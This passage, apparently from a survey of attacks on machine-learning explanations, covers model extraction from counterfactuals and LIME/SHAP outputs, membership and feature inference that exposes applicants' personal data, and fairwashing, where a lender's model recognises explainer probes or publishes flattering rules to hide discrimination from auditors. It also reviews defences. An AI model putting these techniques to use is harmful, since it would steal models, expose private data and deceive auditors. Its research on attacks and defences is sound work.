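This works only if the model is linear and the explainer returns the nearest point in straight-line distance. The bank's counterfactual from the first section instead left the income at 30,000 euros and lowered the debts from 12,000 to 9,000. It reveals a point on the boundary but not the boundary's direction, so the rival needs a second point. If he applies with an income of 20,000, he learns that debts of about 4,900 would be acceptable. Each extra 10,000 euros of income therefore makes up for about 4,100 euros of debts (the exact figure is 4,167). With d features, he would need d such points. Oksuz and colleagues describe work by Otto and others showing that a linear classifier can be recovered exactly from a few targeted queries if the counterfactuals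 are exact.

A neural network's boundary usually bends, so the attacker has to train a copy. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, added each counterfactual to the training set as an extra example with the opposite label. They tested the attack on the Adult data, taken from the 1994 US census, where the model predicts whether someone earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. How closely the copy agreed with the original depended on what the attacker knew about the training data:

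| Attacker's knowledge | Agreement after 1,000 queries |
|---|---|
| Full distribution of the data | 94–95% |
| Distribution of each feature separately | about 93% |
| Only the possible values | 84–86% |

Knowing the network's architecture made little difference to the attack's success. Agreement rose further when the service returned several different counterfactuals per query, which also makes the explanations more useful to customers.

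A copy trained without counterfactuals agreed with the original only 81% of the time, although it used 8,059 queries. This comparison probably exaggerates the leak, because that copy may have learned very little. It predicted people's actual income bracket correctly 76% of the time, about what it would have scored by putting everyone in the lower bracket. On COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending in Florida, agreement without counterfactuals was 71% when the attacker used the original's architecture and 85% when the attacker tried several others. Counterfactuals still raised agreement to about 93%, with slightly fewer queries.

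Wang and colleagues noticed a flaw in this way of training a copy. Suppose that, in the example above, the explainer returns (1.26, 1.68), which is slightly over the boundary. A copy trained only on this point and the query at (0, 0) will tend to place its boundary halfway between them, near 3x + 4y = 5.25. The true boundary is almost twice as far from the query. More queries correct the error, but slowly.

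In their method, DualCF, the attacker submits the counterfactual as a new query and receives a second counterfactual, which might be (1.14, 1.52). The attacker then trains the copy on the two counterfactuals, leaving out the original query. Their midpoint, (1.2, 1.6), is on the true boundary. Both points are close to the boundary wherever the attacker started, so the method also depends less on the choice of first query.

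DualCF requires the service to explain both outcomes. A bank would have to tell successful applicants what would have got them rejected, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge is unusual. Dissanayake and Dutta (2024), in *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*, therefore designed an attack for services that explain only rejections. They proved that an attacker with enough exact counterfactuals can approximate the model's boundary if it encloses a convex region, one without dents. Explaining only rejections does not protect a linear model, because the explanation of a single rejection can reveal the whole boundary.

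### Rebuilding decision trees exactly

A decision tree compares one feature at a time with a threshold, so its boundaries run parallel to the axes. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) uses this property to build a copy that provably gives the same answer as the original on every possible input.

Their attack starts at the centre of the input space and asks for the nearest counterfactual. In their example, the space is a square with sides from 0 to 1. The counterfactual for (0.5, 0.5) is (0.5, 0.4), which reveals a threshold of 0.4 on the second feature. The attacker splits the square at that threshold and repeats the process in each part, asking only for counterfactuals inside that part. In the upper part, he finds a threshold of 0.7 on the first feature. If a part contains no counterfactual, every input in it gets the same decision, so he can stop querying it.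 He gives each new part a provisional label, so he has a usable copy even if he stops early.

The attack uses one query for each cut and one for each finished part. Three thresholds on each of two features produce at most 16 parts, which take 31 queries. Three thresholds on each of ten features could produce over a million parts, which would take about two million queries. Khouna and colleagues compared the number of queries the attack uses with the number needed by a hypothetical attacker who already knows the tree and only has to confirm it. They proved that no other method that divides up the space can guarantee a lower ratio of the first number to the second.

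In experiments, the attack needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than the older method by Tramèr and colleagues, which recognises the leaves of a tree by their scores. The attack also worked on random forests, which combine the votes of many trees. The number of queries grew more slowly than the size of the forest, because many of the trees' branches are redundant.

However, the proof applies only if the explainer always finds the nearest counterfactual, which Khouna and colleagues did with an optimisation program. The explainer must also let the attacker restrict the search to any range of every feature. Some explainers let customers exclude changes to features such as race or gender, but this attack needs much finer control.

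Some attacks work better with less accurate explanations. Khouna and colleagues tested the methods of Aïvodji and colleagues and Wang and colleagues on trees, and the methods produced better copies from approximate counterfactuals than from exact ones. The approximate counterfactuals were more varied and did not all lie right next to the boundary, so the copies had a wider range of examples to learn from.

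### Using LIME and SHAP to choose queries

LIME and SHAP explanations can help an attacker choose the next query. *AUTOLYCUS* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2023) uses these two explainers because major cloud services, including those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, offer them. It targets simple models such as decision trees and logistic regression. The attacker starts with a few sample records and knows the type of model and the possible range of each feature.

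A LIME explanation lists the most influential features and the ranges in which they count for or against the prediction. If the bank's explanation lists debts above 10,000 euros as counting against an applicant, the rival can submit similar applications with debts just below and just above that figure. SHAP values contain no such thresholds, so he can use them only to decide which features are worth changing. He trains a copy of the model on the replies and uses more explanations to choose further queries.

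AUTOLYCUS needed only 100 queries to produce a very similar copy of a logistic model on a breast cancer dataset. No direct comparison with equation-solving exists for that dataset, but equation-solving already needs few queries when a service returns exact probabilities, so AUTOLYCUS is more useful to an attacker who sees only labels and explanations. Complex trees were harder to copy and required more varied sample records.

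The attack failed on images, where LIME and SHAP values for individual pixels did not contain enough information to guide it. This is probably because changing a single pixel rarely changes the prediction, while changing one feature of a loan application often does. But the attack in *Explanation-based data-free model extraction attacks* does make use of image explanations. It uses LIME or Grad-CAM, which highlights important regions of an image, as an additional target for training the copy. Oksuz and colleagues report that it outperformed two methods without explanations on CIFAR-10 and on pictures of house numbers.

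### Defences

The most obvious defence is to perturb the explanations slightly. In *Explanation-based data-free model extraction attacks*, simple perturbations changed the attack's accuracy by at most 0.65 percentage points. The perturbed explanations may still have contained the useful information, or the attack may have got most of its information from the predictions. Telling which would require running the same attack without explanations. Stronger perturbations might work better, but they would also make the explanations less accurate for honest users.

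*Knowledge Distillation-Based Model Extraction Attack using GAN-based Private Counterfactual Explanations* (Ezzeddine, 2024) tests differential privacy as a defence. The service trains a generator with differential privacy to produce counterfactuals, rather than searching for each one. Ordinary counterfactuals made the attacker's copy agree more closely with the original model, while the private ones reduced agreement towards the level reached without any counterfactuals.

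The guarantee covers the records used to train the generator, not the model's weights. Agreement probably fell because the noise makes the counterfactuals less informative about the model's decision boundary, so a provider would have to measure the benefit for each model.

A provider can also look for suspicious patterns of queries. Aïvodji and colleagues doubt that this would stop their attack, since it needs few queries and does not choose them based on earlier replies. The attacker can send them all at once, or spread them over many accounts so that each looks like an ordinary customer's. Aïvodji and colleagues also discuss watermarks, which are hidden patterns in a model's behaviour that let the owner recognise a copy. Watermarks can expose a thief who sells access to the copy, but not one who uses it only within a company.

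A service could defend specifically against the exact attack on trees by stopping customers from restricting the search to arbitrary ranges, or by returning approximate counterfactuals instead of the nearest ones. Either change would remove a condition that the proof depends on. But an attacker could still train an approximate copy, and approximate counterfactuals might even make that copy better.

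Where the law permits it, a provider could stop giving explanations. This would remove the savings described above, but attackers can produce some explanations themselves. Zhao (2024), in *Fully Exploiting Every Real Sample SuperPixel Sample Gradient Model Stealing*, estimates gradients from a model's predictions by changing whole patches of an image, because changing one pixel at a time would take too many queries. Oksuz and colleagues describe another attack, XaMEA, that also works on services that give no explanations. Their attacker derived his own explanations and kept part of the advantage that the provider's would have given him.

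## Explanations that reveal personal data

Explanations can expose people's personal data as well as the bank's model. An attacker may submit a borrower's record, which he usually already has, and use the explanation to work out whether the bank trained its model on that record. He may also get hold of a letter explaining a decision to an applicant and use it to work out what she wrote in her application, even if her record was never in the training data.

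For this reason, Oksuz and colleagues recommend that a security analysis identify three people: the caller, who sends the query; the data subject, whose record the system explains; and the adversary. A limit on queries can slow an adversary who queries the service directly, but it does little against one who reads explanation letters sent to other people.

### Gradients and membership

Training tends to push a model's decision boundary away from the training records. Close to the boundary, a small change in the input can change the score a lot, so the gradient is large. The gradient is smaller further away, so a small gradient is weak evidence that a record was in the training data.

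Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, built a membership inference attack on this difference. The attacker treats the explanation as a list of numbers v₁, …, vₙ with mean μ and computes its variance, which they define as

Var(v) = (v₁ − μ)² + … + (vₙ − μ)².

If the variance is below a threshold, the attacker labels the record as a member of the training data. To find a good threshold, the attacker trains "shadow models" on similar data, knowing which records each model was trained on.

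For the bank's applicant with a score of 0.62, the gradient was (0.118, −0.283), with a variance of 0.080. For an applicant with a score of 0.95, it would be (0.024, −0.057), with a variance of 0.003. But the bank's model is too simple for the attack because it has only three parameters and cannot memorise individual borrowers, so members and non-members get similar scores. An attacker who knows the model's weights can also compute the gradient, and therefore the variance, from the score alone.

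Shokri and colleagues tested the attack on neural networks. Half of the records they tested were members, so random guessing would have been right half the time.

| Dataset | Features | Accuracy on training records | Accuracy on new records | Gradient attack beat guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase (shopping histories) | 600 | 100% | 75% | yes |
| Texas (hospital stays) | 6,170 | 98% | 52% | yes |
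| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 3,072 | 97% | 29% | no |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 3,072 | 93% | 53% | no |
| Hospital (diabetes patients) | 127 | 64% | 61% | no |
| Adult (census incomes) | 104 | 85% | 85% | no |

On the Hospital and Adult data, the models performed about as well on new records as on their training records, so any attack had little to detect. The image classifiers memorised a lot, but their gradients varied so much from one image to the next that gradient variance was a poor indicator of membership. On artificial data, gradient size was almost uncorrelated with membership up to about 100 features, and became informative between roughly 1,000 and 10,000.

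Even where the attack worked, the explanation mostly substituted for other information. An attacker who knows a record's true label can often compute the model's loss on it, and Shokri and colleagues found no evidence that the gradient leaked anything beyond that. The gradient matters more if the service returns only a label and an explanation.

The attack did no better than guessing against LIME or SmoothGrad. Shokri and colleagues suspect that these explainers query the model on altered inputs that look unlike real data, so the model's behaviour on them reveals little about what it memorised. They regard this as a flaw in the explainers, because a good explanation of a model that has memorised a record should reflect that. The evidence about LIME is limited, however. LIME is slow, so they tested it on models trained on only 1,000 records. At that size the gradient attack also failed on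 the Purchase data, so only the Texas data allow a useful comparison between LIME and gradients.

Average accuracy also makes the attack look more dangerous than it is. In *DeepLeak*, Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026) compared attacks on image classifiers with seven explainers. On CIFAR-100, the attack of Shokri and colleagues had an accuracy of 71–78%, higher than in the original experiments. But at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it identified at most 0.6% of the training-set members.

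### Explainers that return training records

Some explainers estimate, for each training record, how the model's loss on a case would change without that record, and return the few records with the largest effect as the explanation. A training record often has a large effect on the model's prediction for that same record, so an attacker can submit a record and check whether the explainer returns it. If it does, the attacker knows that the record was in the training data.

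Shokri and colleagues tested an explainer that returns the five training records with the most influence on a prediction, using models trained on about 2,000 records. When they queried a model with one of its own training records, the explanation included that record 63% of the time for diabetes patients, 21% for census data and 24% for pictures of dogs and fish.

Unusual records were often more exposed. Among the diabetes patients, the explainer returned the records of all children under ten, although with 2,000 patients this was only about four children per run. It returned pictures of birds, which made up 0.6% of the dog and fish collection, 84% of the time. But rare groups were not always more exposed. In the census data, the explainer returned the records of only 1% of people under 20, probably because almost none of them had a high income and the model could predict this without memorising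 anyone.

An attacker can extract training records without having any records to submit. Shokri and colleagues designed queries on which the records they had already found would have no influence, so the explainer had to return a new one. They recovered 1,790 of the 1,800 training examples in the dog and fish dataset, which had 2,048 features. The census and diabetes datasets had far fewer features, and they recovered only about 92 of 2,000 records from the first and about 81 of 2,000 from the second. Because these are complete training records, the attacker learns much more from them than from a successful membership test.

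A company could instead explain the whole system by publishing a simple model that imitates it, such as a decision tree. The imitation can also leak personal data. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 review, describes experiments by Naretto and others in which membership inference succeeded more often against such imitations than against the original black-box models.

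### The distance to a counterfactual

If training pushes the decision boundary away from training records, a rejected applicant whose record was in the training data should need a larger change to get approved. *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse* (Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel, 2022) uses the size of this change, or distance, for membership inference. The attacker sees no scores and only one counterfactual per person, which is an altered version of their record that the model would approve. The simplest attack labels everyone whose distance exceeds a threshold as a member. A stronger attack trains shadow models without the person's record to estimate the normal distance, then checks whether the real distance is unusual.

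The stronger version of the attack did best on HELOC, a dataset on home-equity credit lines. Its area under the curve was 0.679, meaning it ranked a random member above a random non-member 67.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it identified 5.13% of members.

Most of the other results were close to chance. On the Adult data and on records of diabetes patients, the area under the curve was between 0.497 and 0.510. Even on HELOC, the attack found 5.13% of members with only one of three explainers, CCHVAE, and at most 3.7% with the other two at the same false-positive rate.

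For CCHVAE, Pawelczyk and colleagues also had to reverse the rule and look for short distances instead of long ones. They attribute this to CCHVAE's use of a generative model to produce counterfactuals, since such models tend to produce outputs that resemble their training records. This is plausible, but it means the best result does not support the original idea about the boundary. A real attacker would have to find out whether short or long distances indicate training records, perhaps by using shadow models.

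The attack may be more dangerous for records with many features. In tests on artificial data with thousands of features, the distance revealed more about membership than the model's loss did. The three real datasets had fewer than 50 features each.

### How much the explanation adds to stronger attacks

Liu, Wu and others published a stronger attack in 2024. The attacker uses an explanation to find the most important features, alters them and observes how the model's score changes. The change tends to differ between members and non-members. In the comparison by Ben Hmida and colleagues, this attack found about 16% of members on CIFAR-100 at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

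Oksuz and colleagues point out that the improvement depends on both the explanations and a new procedure that sends several queries per record. In the comparison by Ben Hmida and colleagues, the attack found between 15.7% and 16.5% of members with each of the seven explainers, although the explainers work very differently. The scores and the repeated queries may therefore account for most of the attack's success.

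Ben Hmida and colleagues avoided this problem with an attack that uses only the explanation, without labels or scores. They trained a classifier to recognise members from explanations produced by a shadow model. On a traffic-sign dataset, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it identified 43.5% of members from Integrated Gradients explanations, 28.8% from SHAP and 21.5% from LIME. If these figures are right, explainers that query the model with altered inputs are less safe than Shokri and colleagues suspected.

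There are reasons to doubt the size of the leak:

- *Different kinds of image.* In a first version, the members and non-members used to train the attack came from the same source, and it found only 0.07–0.52% of members on CIFAR-10. It improved when the non-members came from a different source. The classifier may therefore have learned partly to recognise where an image came from, rather than whether it was in the training data.
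- *A well-informed attacker.* The main experiments assume that the attacker already has some of the training images. When he had only other images, the share of members found from LIME explanations on CIFAR-10 fell from 10.3% to 4.6%, although for SHAP it stayed at about 5%.
- *Selection.* The researchers ran the attack with 20 random seeds and reported the best one.

Still, the weak first version found 0.41% of members from SHAP explanations, four times the false-positive rate. SHAP probably leaks some membership information, but how much is unclear.

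### Working back from a Shapley value

The applicant in the intercepted letter faces a more direct risk, because an explanation of her case depends on what she wrote. For a linear model the attacker can work backwards exactly. Suppose that

f(x) = b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ,

that the features are independent, and that the explainer replaces any feature it has not yet added with its mean, μᵢ. Adding feature i then replaces wᵢμᵢ in the sum with wᵢxᵢ, whichever features came before it. Its contribution is the same in every order, so the average over all orders is also

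φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ).

Solving for the feature gives

xᵢ = μᵢ + φᵢ / wᵢ.

Suppose a lender's model gives age a weight of 0.02 per year, and the mean age is 40. If the lender's letter to an applicant shows a Shapley value of 0.3 for age, the applicant is 40 + 0.3 / 0.02 = 55 years old.

The attacker can work out the weight and the mean by submitting two applications of his own. If ages 30 and 50 get Shapley values of −0.2 and 0.2, the weight is 0.02 per year and the mean age is 40. The formula can fail if the features are correlated, because some explainers then use one feature to adjust the expected values of the others.

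The features that matter most to the decision are the easiest to recover. If the letter rounds Shapley values to one decimal, the attacker still knows that the applicant is between 52.5 and 57.5 years old. If age's weight were 0.002, the same rounding would leave the applicant's age uncertain by 25 years in either direction.

According to Oksuz and colleagues, Toma and Kikuchi recovered the exact inputs of linear regression from Shapley values. Luo, Jiang and Xiao (2022), in *Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values*, attacked neural networks, ensembles of decision trees and other nonlinear models. They trained their own models and deployed them on Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure, and also tested IBM's explanation software. They assume that the attacker sees the victim's Shapley values but not the victim's features. Some explanation reports leave out the features, but others print them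 next to the Shapley values, so anyone who sees the report can read them without an attack.

In one attack studied by Luo and colleagues, the attacker has records of other people similar to the victim. He submits these records, collects their Shapley values and trains a small network to turn the values back into features. With 100 queries, his estimates were off by about 10% of a feature's range on average. On the Adult data, the average error was 7.7% of the range, compared with 19.3% for random guesses based on the distribution of the data. With LIME explanations, the error was 18.8%, hardly better than guessing. Luo and colleagues attribute the difference to the fixed formula behind Shapley values, whereas the relation between features and LIME weights changes from one record to another.

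Another attacker knows nothing about the data and submits random records. To estimate a victim's age, he picks at least 30 records whose Shapley values for age are closest to the victim's and averages their ages. If those ages spread over more than 40% of the possible range, he makes no estimate for that feature. With 100 queries, he estimated 28% to 95% of features, depending on the model and the data, with an average error of about 14% of the range. Luo and colleagues call the share of features estimated the "success rate", but it includes features whose estimates were bad.

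Smooth models were easier to attack. With 1,000 queries to Google's service, the attacker with random records produced estimates for 80–98% of features if the model was a neural network, and for 49–59% if it was a random forest. A theorem that motivated the attack using similar records has since been withdrawn from the paper because its proof contained an error, but the experiments do not depend on the theorem.

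### Faces and omitted attributes

Xuejun Zhao and others used explanations to reconstruct images, including faces. In their attack, the attacker trains a network on other images to reconstruct the original from the target model's prediction and explanation. A saliency map has the same layout as the photograph, so unlike a list of scores, it can show roughly where the outline of a face or the eyes are. According to Ben Hmida and colleagues, maps based on the target model's internal activations leaked more than gradients did.

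Withholding explanations does not entirely stop this attack. Oksuz and colleagues report that when the target gives none, the attacker can train a substitute model and use its explanations to improve the reconstruction.

Duddu and Boutet used explanations to infer attributes such as race and gender, even for models that do not take those attributes as input. A lender might leave gender out of its model but still use occupation and working hours, which correlate with it. An attacker who has explanations for people whose gender is known can learn how the contributions of these features tend to differ by gender, then use that pattern to infer another applicant's gender from their explanation. The explanation probably adds little if the attacker already knows the applicant's occupation and hours.

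### Defences for people in the training data

Differentially private training can protect these people, but only if the guarantee also covers the explainer. For counterfactuals, Pawelczyk and colleagues require the whole procedure that produces them to satisfy it, which for CCHVAE includes the generative model. With budget ε and no failure probability, an attacker's balanced accuracy, the average of his success rates on members and non-members, is then at most

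1/2 + (1 − e^−ε)/2.

That is 55% for ε = 0.1 and 82% for ε = 1. Private training lowers accuracy, and it can also shift the decision boundary, so the changes that a counterfactual recommends may become larger and harder for the applicant to make.

MemGuard, a defence that Jia and others published in 2019, protects only the confidence scores. It adds noise that makes it hard for an attacker's classifier to tell members from non-members, but leaves the predicted label unchanged. If the service still computes gradients from the original model, they carry the same information as before. The explanation-only attack by Ben Hmida and colleagues does not use scores, so MemGuard would not affect it. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* describes another attack, which uses only labels and Shapley values. A service could compute LIME explanations from the noisy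 scores instead, but they would then partly explain the noise.

Ben Hmida and colleagues changed the explanations themselves. For explainers with adjustable settings, they searched for settings that leak less, such as dividing an image into fewer and larger regions for SHAP. For simple gradient maps, they cut off extreme values ("clipping"), set weak values to zero ("masking") and added random noise. They compared this with differentially private training at ε = 8, which cost the model 10% of its accuracy. On CIFAR-10, their attack found these shares of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%:

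| Explainer | Default settings | Changed explanations | Private training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 5.24% | 0.06% | 0.32% |
| LIME | 10.26% | 0.12% | 0.00% |
| ProtoDash | 14.90% | 0.00% | 13.84% |
| Anchors | 45.44% | 14.16% | 41.79% |

Private training did little to protect explanations from ProtoDash and Anchors. ProtoDash explains a prediction with representative examples from a dataset. If those examples come from the raw training data, the privacy guarantee does not cover them. Anchors looks for parts of the input that are enough to keep the prediction the same. It needs only the model, so private training should have helped. The Anchors result would make sense if the attack was detecting some property of the images rather than their membership in the training set. The attack's dependence on non-members from a different source also suggests this.

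Noise seems to prevent most of the leakage from the changed gradient maps. On the traffic signs, noise alone reduced leakage from 5.48% to 0.13% for saliency maps, while clipping alone reduced it to 1.72%. Masking alone removed the leak but made the maps much less stable.

Ben Hmida and colleagues report that the explanations lost at most 3.3% of their usefulness on average. They measured usefulness by how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. A blank explanation map would get a perfect score, so this measure does not show that the altered explanations still describe the model correctly. The method also has no formal guarantee, and a better attack might find information that the tested attack missed.

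### Defences for the person in the letter

Differentially private training does not protect the applicant whose letter the attacker has read, because the guarantee covers training records and hers may not be among them. Suppose private training changes the weight of age from 0.02 to 0.021. The attacker's own two applications go through the same model, so he can measure the new weight and recover her age from her letter just as easily.

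The bank could randomise the explanation instead. *Explanations Leak* (2026) notes that researchers have applied differential privacy to explanations as well as to models. But hiding what an applicant wrote would take enough noise to make any two applicants' explanations nearly indistinguishable. Luo and colleagues conclude that differential privacy is unsuitable here, because explanations that are nearly the same for everyone can't explain individual cases.

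They tested weaker measures, with mixed results. Restricting each Shapley value to 5, 10 or 20 possible levels hindered the attacker with random records but hardly affected the one who trained a network on similar records. Dropout, a training method that usually reduces memorisation, often made the attacks more accurate because it makes the model smoother. Publishing Shapley values only for the most important features limits how many features an attacker can recover, but those features are the easiest to recover. On the Adult data, publishing values for only a fifth of the features slightly reduced the attacker's average error, from 9.1% to 8.2% of the range.

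Controlling who can read explanation letters may help more when the risk is theft. Luo and colleagues warn that companies may send explanations to outside firms unencrypted, and that customers may post them online, because neither group realises how much personal data they contain. They argue that people should have a right to have explanations deleted. A bank could start by storing its explanation letters as carefully as it stores the applications they relate to.

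## Explanations built to mislead an auditor

The attackers discussed so far have been outsiders, but a model's owner can also manipulate its explanations. If regulators and rejected applicants judge a lender's model by its explanations, the lender can keep rejecting women because they are women and change only the explanations to hide this.

### A model that recognises the explainer's probes

LIME and SHAP query a model on altered records, or probes. Many probes look nothing like real applications, so a model can distinguish the two and respond differently to each.

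Suppose a lender's form asks for both monthly and annual income, and on real applications the annual figure is always twelve times the monthly one. The model checks this first. If the figures match, it approves men and declines women. If they don't, it ignores sex and approves anyone with debts below 10,000 euros. A woman applies, and an auditor uses LIME to explain the decision:

| Record | Sex | Monthly income | Annual income | Debts | Decision |
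|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real application | woman | 2,500 | 30,000 | 12,000 | decline |
| Probe | man | 2,600 | 29,000 | 12,500 | decline |
| Probe | woman | 2,400 | 31,000 | 8,500 | approve |
| Probe | man | 2,300 | 30,500 | 9,000 | approve |
| Probe | woman | 2,700 | 28,000 | 13,000 | decline |

The applicant's sex doesn't affect the model's decisions on LIME's probes, so LIME attributes the refusal of her loan to her debts. But a man with the same income and debts would have got the loan.

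Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built models of this kind. Each one combines a biased rule f with an innocent rule ψ:

e(x) = f(x) if x looks like real data, and ψ(x) otherwise.

They altered real records the way the explainer would, by adding random noise to every feature for LIME or replacing some features with typical values for SHAP. Then they trained a random forest to tell the altered records from the real ones, instead of writing a check by hand.

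The experiments used three datasets: COMPAS, with 6,172 defendants in Florida; Communities and Crime, with 1,994 American communities; and German Credit, with 1,000 loan applicants. For COMPAS and Communities and Crime, the biased rule used only race, and the innocent rule used a made-up feature unrelated to race. For German Credit, the biased rule used only gender, and the innocent rule used the size of the loan repayments relative to income.

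Because the biased rules used nothing but the sensitive feature, an accurate explainer would rank it first every time. On the 10% of records kept for testing, the attack removed it from first place this often:

| Dataset | LIME | SHAP | Same decisions as the biased rule (SHAP version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | 91% | 85% | 80% |

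In LIME's explanation for one COMPAS defendant, the attack changed the weight of race from −0.42 to 0 and the weight of the made-up feature from 0 to 0.42.

The models built to fool LIME made exactly the same decisions on real records as the biased rule, but those built to fool SHAP did not (last column). They could depart from the rule only when the detector mistook a real record for a probe, so they hid their bias partly by discriminating less. SHAP's probes are probably harder to recognise because they keep some of the real record's values. In the lending example, some probes would take both income figures from the same person and pass the check.

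The attack was also less effective against SHAP when the innocent rule used two made-up features instead of one. It then removed race from the top of SHAP's ranking in only 67% of cases on COMPAS and 71% on Communities and Crime. Shapley values must add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. When no single feature accounts for that difference, SHAP tends to spread it over several, including race.

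An auditor gains little by adjusting the explainer's settings, since the attack worked equally well when Slack and colleagues changed how LIME weights nearby probes or how many typical records SHAP uses. Switching explainers helped more, because models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP. An auditor should therefore not tell the lender in advance which explainer she will use.

Gradient explanations need no probes, but an owner can manipulate them too. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) uses a theorem from geometry to show that if real records lie on a thin surface within the space of possible inputs, a model can keep the same outputs on that surface while its gradients at right angles to it take any values the owner chooses. For example, if a model codes men as 0 and women as 1, no real applicant has a value in between, so the owner can keep the score flat near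 0 and 1 and make it drop at 0.5. The gradient for sex is then zero for every applicant, although changing an applicant's code from 0 to 1 still lowers the score.

### Choosing a flattering explanation

A lender can also leave its model alone and publish a simpler model as the explanation. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, showed how to find one that makes the original look fair. Their program, LaundryML, searches for short lists of if-then rules that minimise

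(1 − β) · disagreement + β · unfairness + λK.

Disagreement is the share of cases in which the rules and the original model decide differently. Unfairness is the gap between two groups' rates of favourable decisions, K is the number of rules, and β and λ are the weights on unfairness and K. LaundryML produces many candidate sets of rules, and the lender picks the one that suits it.

An explanation can match most of a model's decisions and still greatly understate the gap in how the model treats two groups. Suppose a lender approves 70 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women, a gap of 20 percentage points. A published rule that approves 62 men and 58 women has a gap of only 4 points, but it can match the lender's decisions for up to 184 of the 200 applicants, or 92%. When the groups are equally large, each percentage point of disagreement can hide two points of the gap.

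Aïvodji and colleagues tested the method on random forests and chose the most faithful rule list that at least halved the unfairness. On the Adult census data, the gap between men and women fell from 0.13 to 0.058, and the rules agreed with the original model 90.8% of the time. The auditing tool FairML ranked gender second in importance in the original model and last in the rules. On Florida reoffending data, the racial gap fell from 0.17 to 0.080, and race dropped from fifth place to thirteenth.

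The Florida rules agreed with the original only 74.8% of the time, so an auditor who compared them with actual decisions would find a mismatch in about one case in four. The Adult figure is higher, but a rule that put everyone in the lower income bracket would probably also agree with most decisions, and it would have no gender gap.

LaundryML can also justify decisions one at a time. Aïvodji and colleagues applied it to 2,634 women whom the Adult model had put in the lower income bracket. With the strongest fairness setting, it found a rule list with no gender gap for each woman. This was a weak test, because each list only had to match the woman's own decision and treat men and women with similar records equally, so a rule that rejected everyone with a similar record would pass.

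In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found that a set of rules chosen to satisfy one group of complainants can also rationalise later decisions, and even those of other models. Agreement had tended to be slightly lower on new cases in the 2019 experiments. They concluded that fairwashing would be difficult to detect. They proposed measuring the risk by the range of unfairness among all explanations that imitate a model well, because a wide range lets the owner choose how fair to appear.

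A lender may not need a special algorithm to give a misleading explanation. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes a bank that favours one demographic group. The bank could tell a rejected applicant that she would have got the loan if she belonged to that group, or that she would have got it with twice her income. Both statements may be true, and the bank can hide its favouritism by giving only the second.

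Preparing the data differently can have a similar effect. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) gives an example in which SHAP ranked age as the most important feature for one person, with a weight of 0.99. The researchers then sorted ages into 12 equal ranges and replaced each age with the median of its range. Age fell to fifth place, with a weight of 0.37, although the model and explainer were the same. In some cases its rank changed by as many as 20 places. Because grouping ages is so common, an auditor would have trouble proving that a lender did it to deceive her.

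### Changing the saliency map but not the prediction

Someone who controls neither the model nor the explainer can still manipulate an explanation by altering the input. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019), Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues made barely visible changes to photographs that turned the saliency maps into ones they had chosen. In one demonstration, the map displayed the words "this explanation was manipulated".

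Their method starts from an image x and a target map t, and adjusts a copy x′ to minimise

‖h(x′) − t‖² + γ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²,

where h is the saliency map, g the network's output and γ a weight. The first term pulls the map towards the target, and the second keeps the prediction where it was. They tried this on 100 photographs with each of six explanation methods, taking the target map from another photograph, for example using a cat's map for a picture of a dog. The maps came out close to their targets, and the predicted class never changed.

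The proposed cause is geometric. Inputs that produce the same output form a surface, like a contour line on a map, and the gradient is always at right angles to it. Where the surface bends sharply, a short step along it changes the gradient's direction but not the output.

In the small network from the discussion of model extraction, f(x, y) = max(x + y, 0) + max(2x − y, 0), a small change in the input can change the gradient sharply while leaving the output the same. At (0.49, 1.01) the output is 1.50 and the gradient is (1, 1), so both features seem equally important. At (0.50, 0.99) the output is still 1.50, but the gradient is (3, 0), so only the first feature seems to matter.

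Dombrowski and colleagues proved a limit on how far the gradient can turn in a smoothed network. If p and q are two inputs with the same output, and h is now the gradient scaled to length one, then

‖h(p) − h(q)‖ ≤ |λ| · d(p, q) ≤ βC · d(p, q).

In this formula, d is the distance between the inputs along the surface, λ is the surface's greatest curvature, C is a constant that depends on the network's weights, and β measures how sharply each hidden unit switches on. An ordinary ReLU unit, max(z, 0), has a kink where the curvature is infinite. Replacing it with the smooth function (1/β) · log(1 + e^(βz)) rounds off the kink, and a smaller β makes it rounder.

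This suggests defending the explanations by computing them from a smoothed copy of the model, leaving the model itself unchanged. In the experiments, lowering β restored the original maps. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed maps directly, but these were much harder to manipulate. The drawback is that the map then explains a slightly different network from the one that made the prediction.

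Explanations of audio models have the same weakness. In *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models*, Kitłowski, Wiącek and Modrzejewski (2026) used inaudible changes to distort the explanations of systems that detect fake recordings, without changing the systems' verdicts.

*EnsembleSHAP* (2026) offers a formal guarantee for a related problem, in which an attacker alters a few features to change the prediction itself. For models that vote over random subsets of features, the method provably ranks a minimum number of the altered features among the most important. Neither this guarantee nor smoothing prevents deception by a dishonest owner, who can use another explainer.

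### Can explanations work between opponents?

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), Bordt, Finck and colleagues argue that better explainers cannot solve this problem. They distinguish cooperative contexts, such as a developer looking for errors in her own model, from adversarial ones, such as a dispute between a lender and a rejected applicant. The developer wants the most informative explanation she can get, but the lender, who produces the explanation in the dispute, wants one that nobody can contest.

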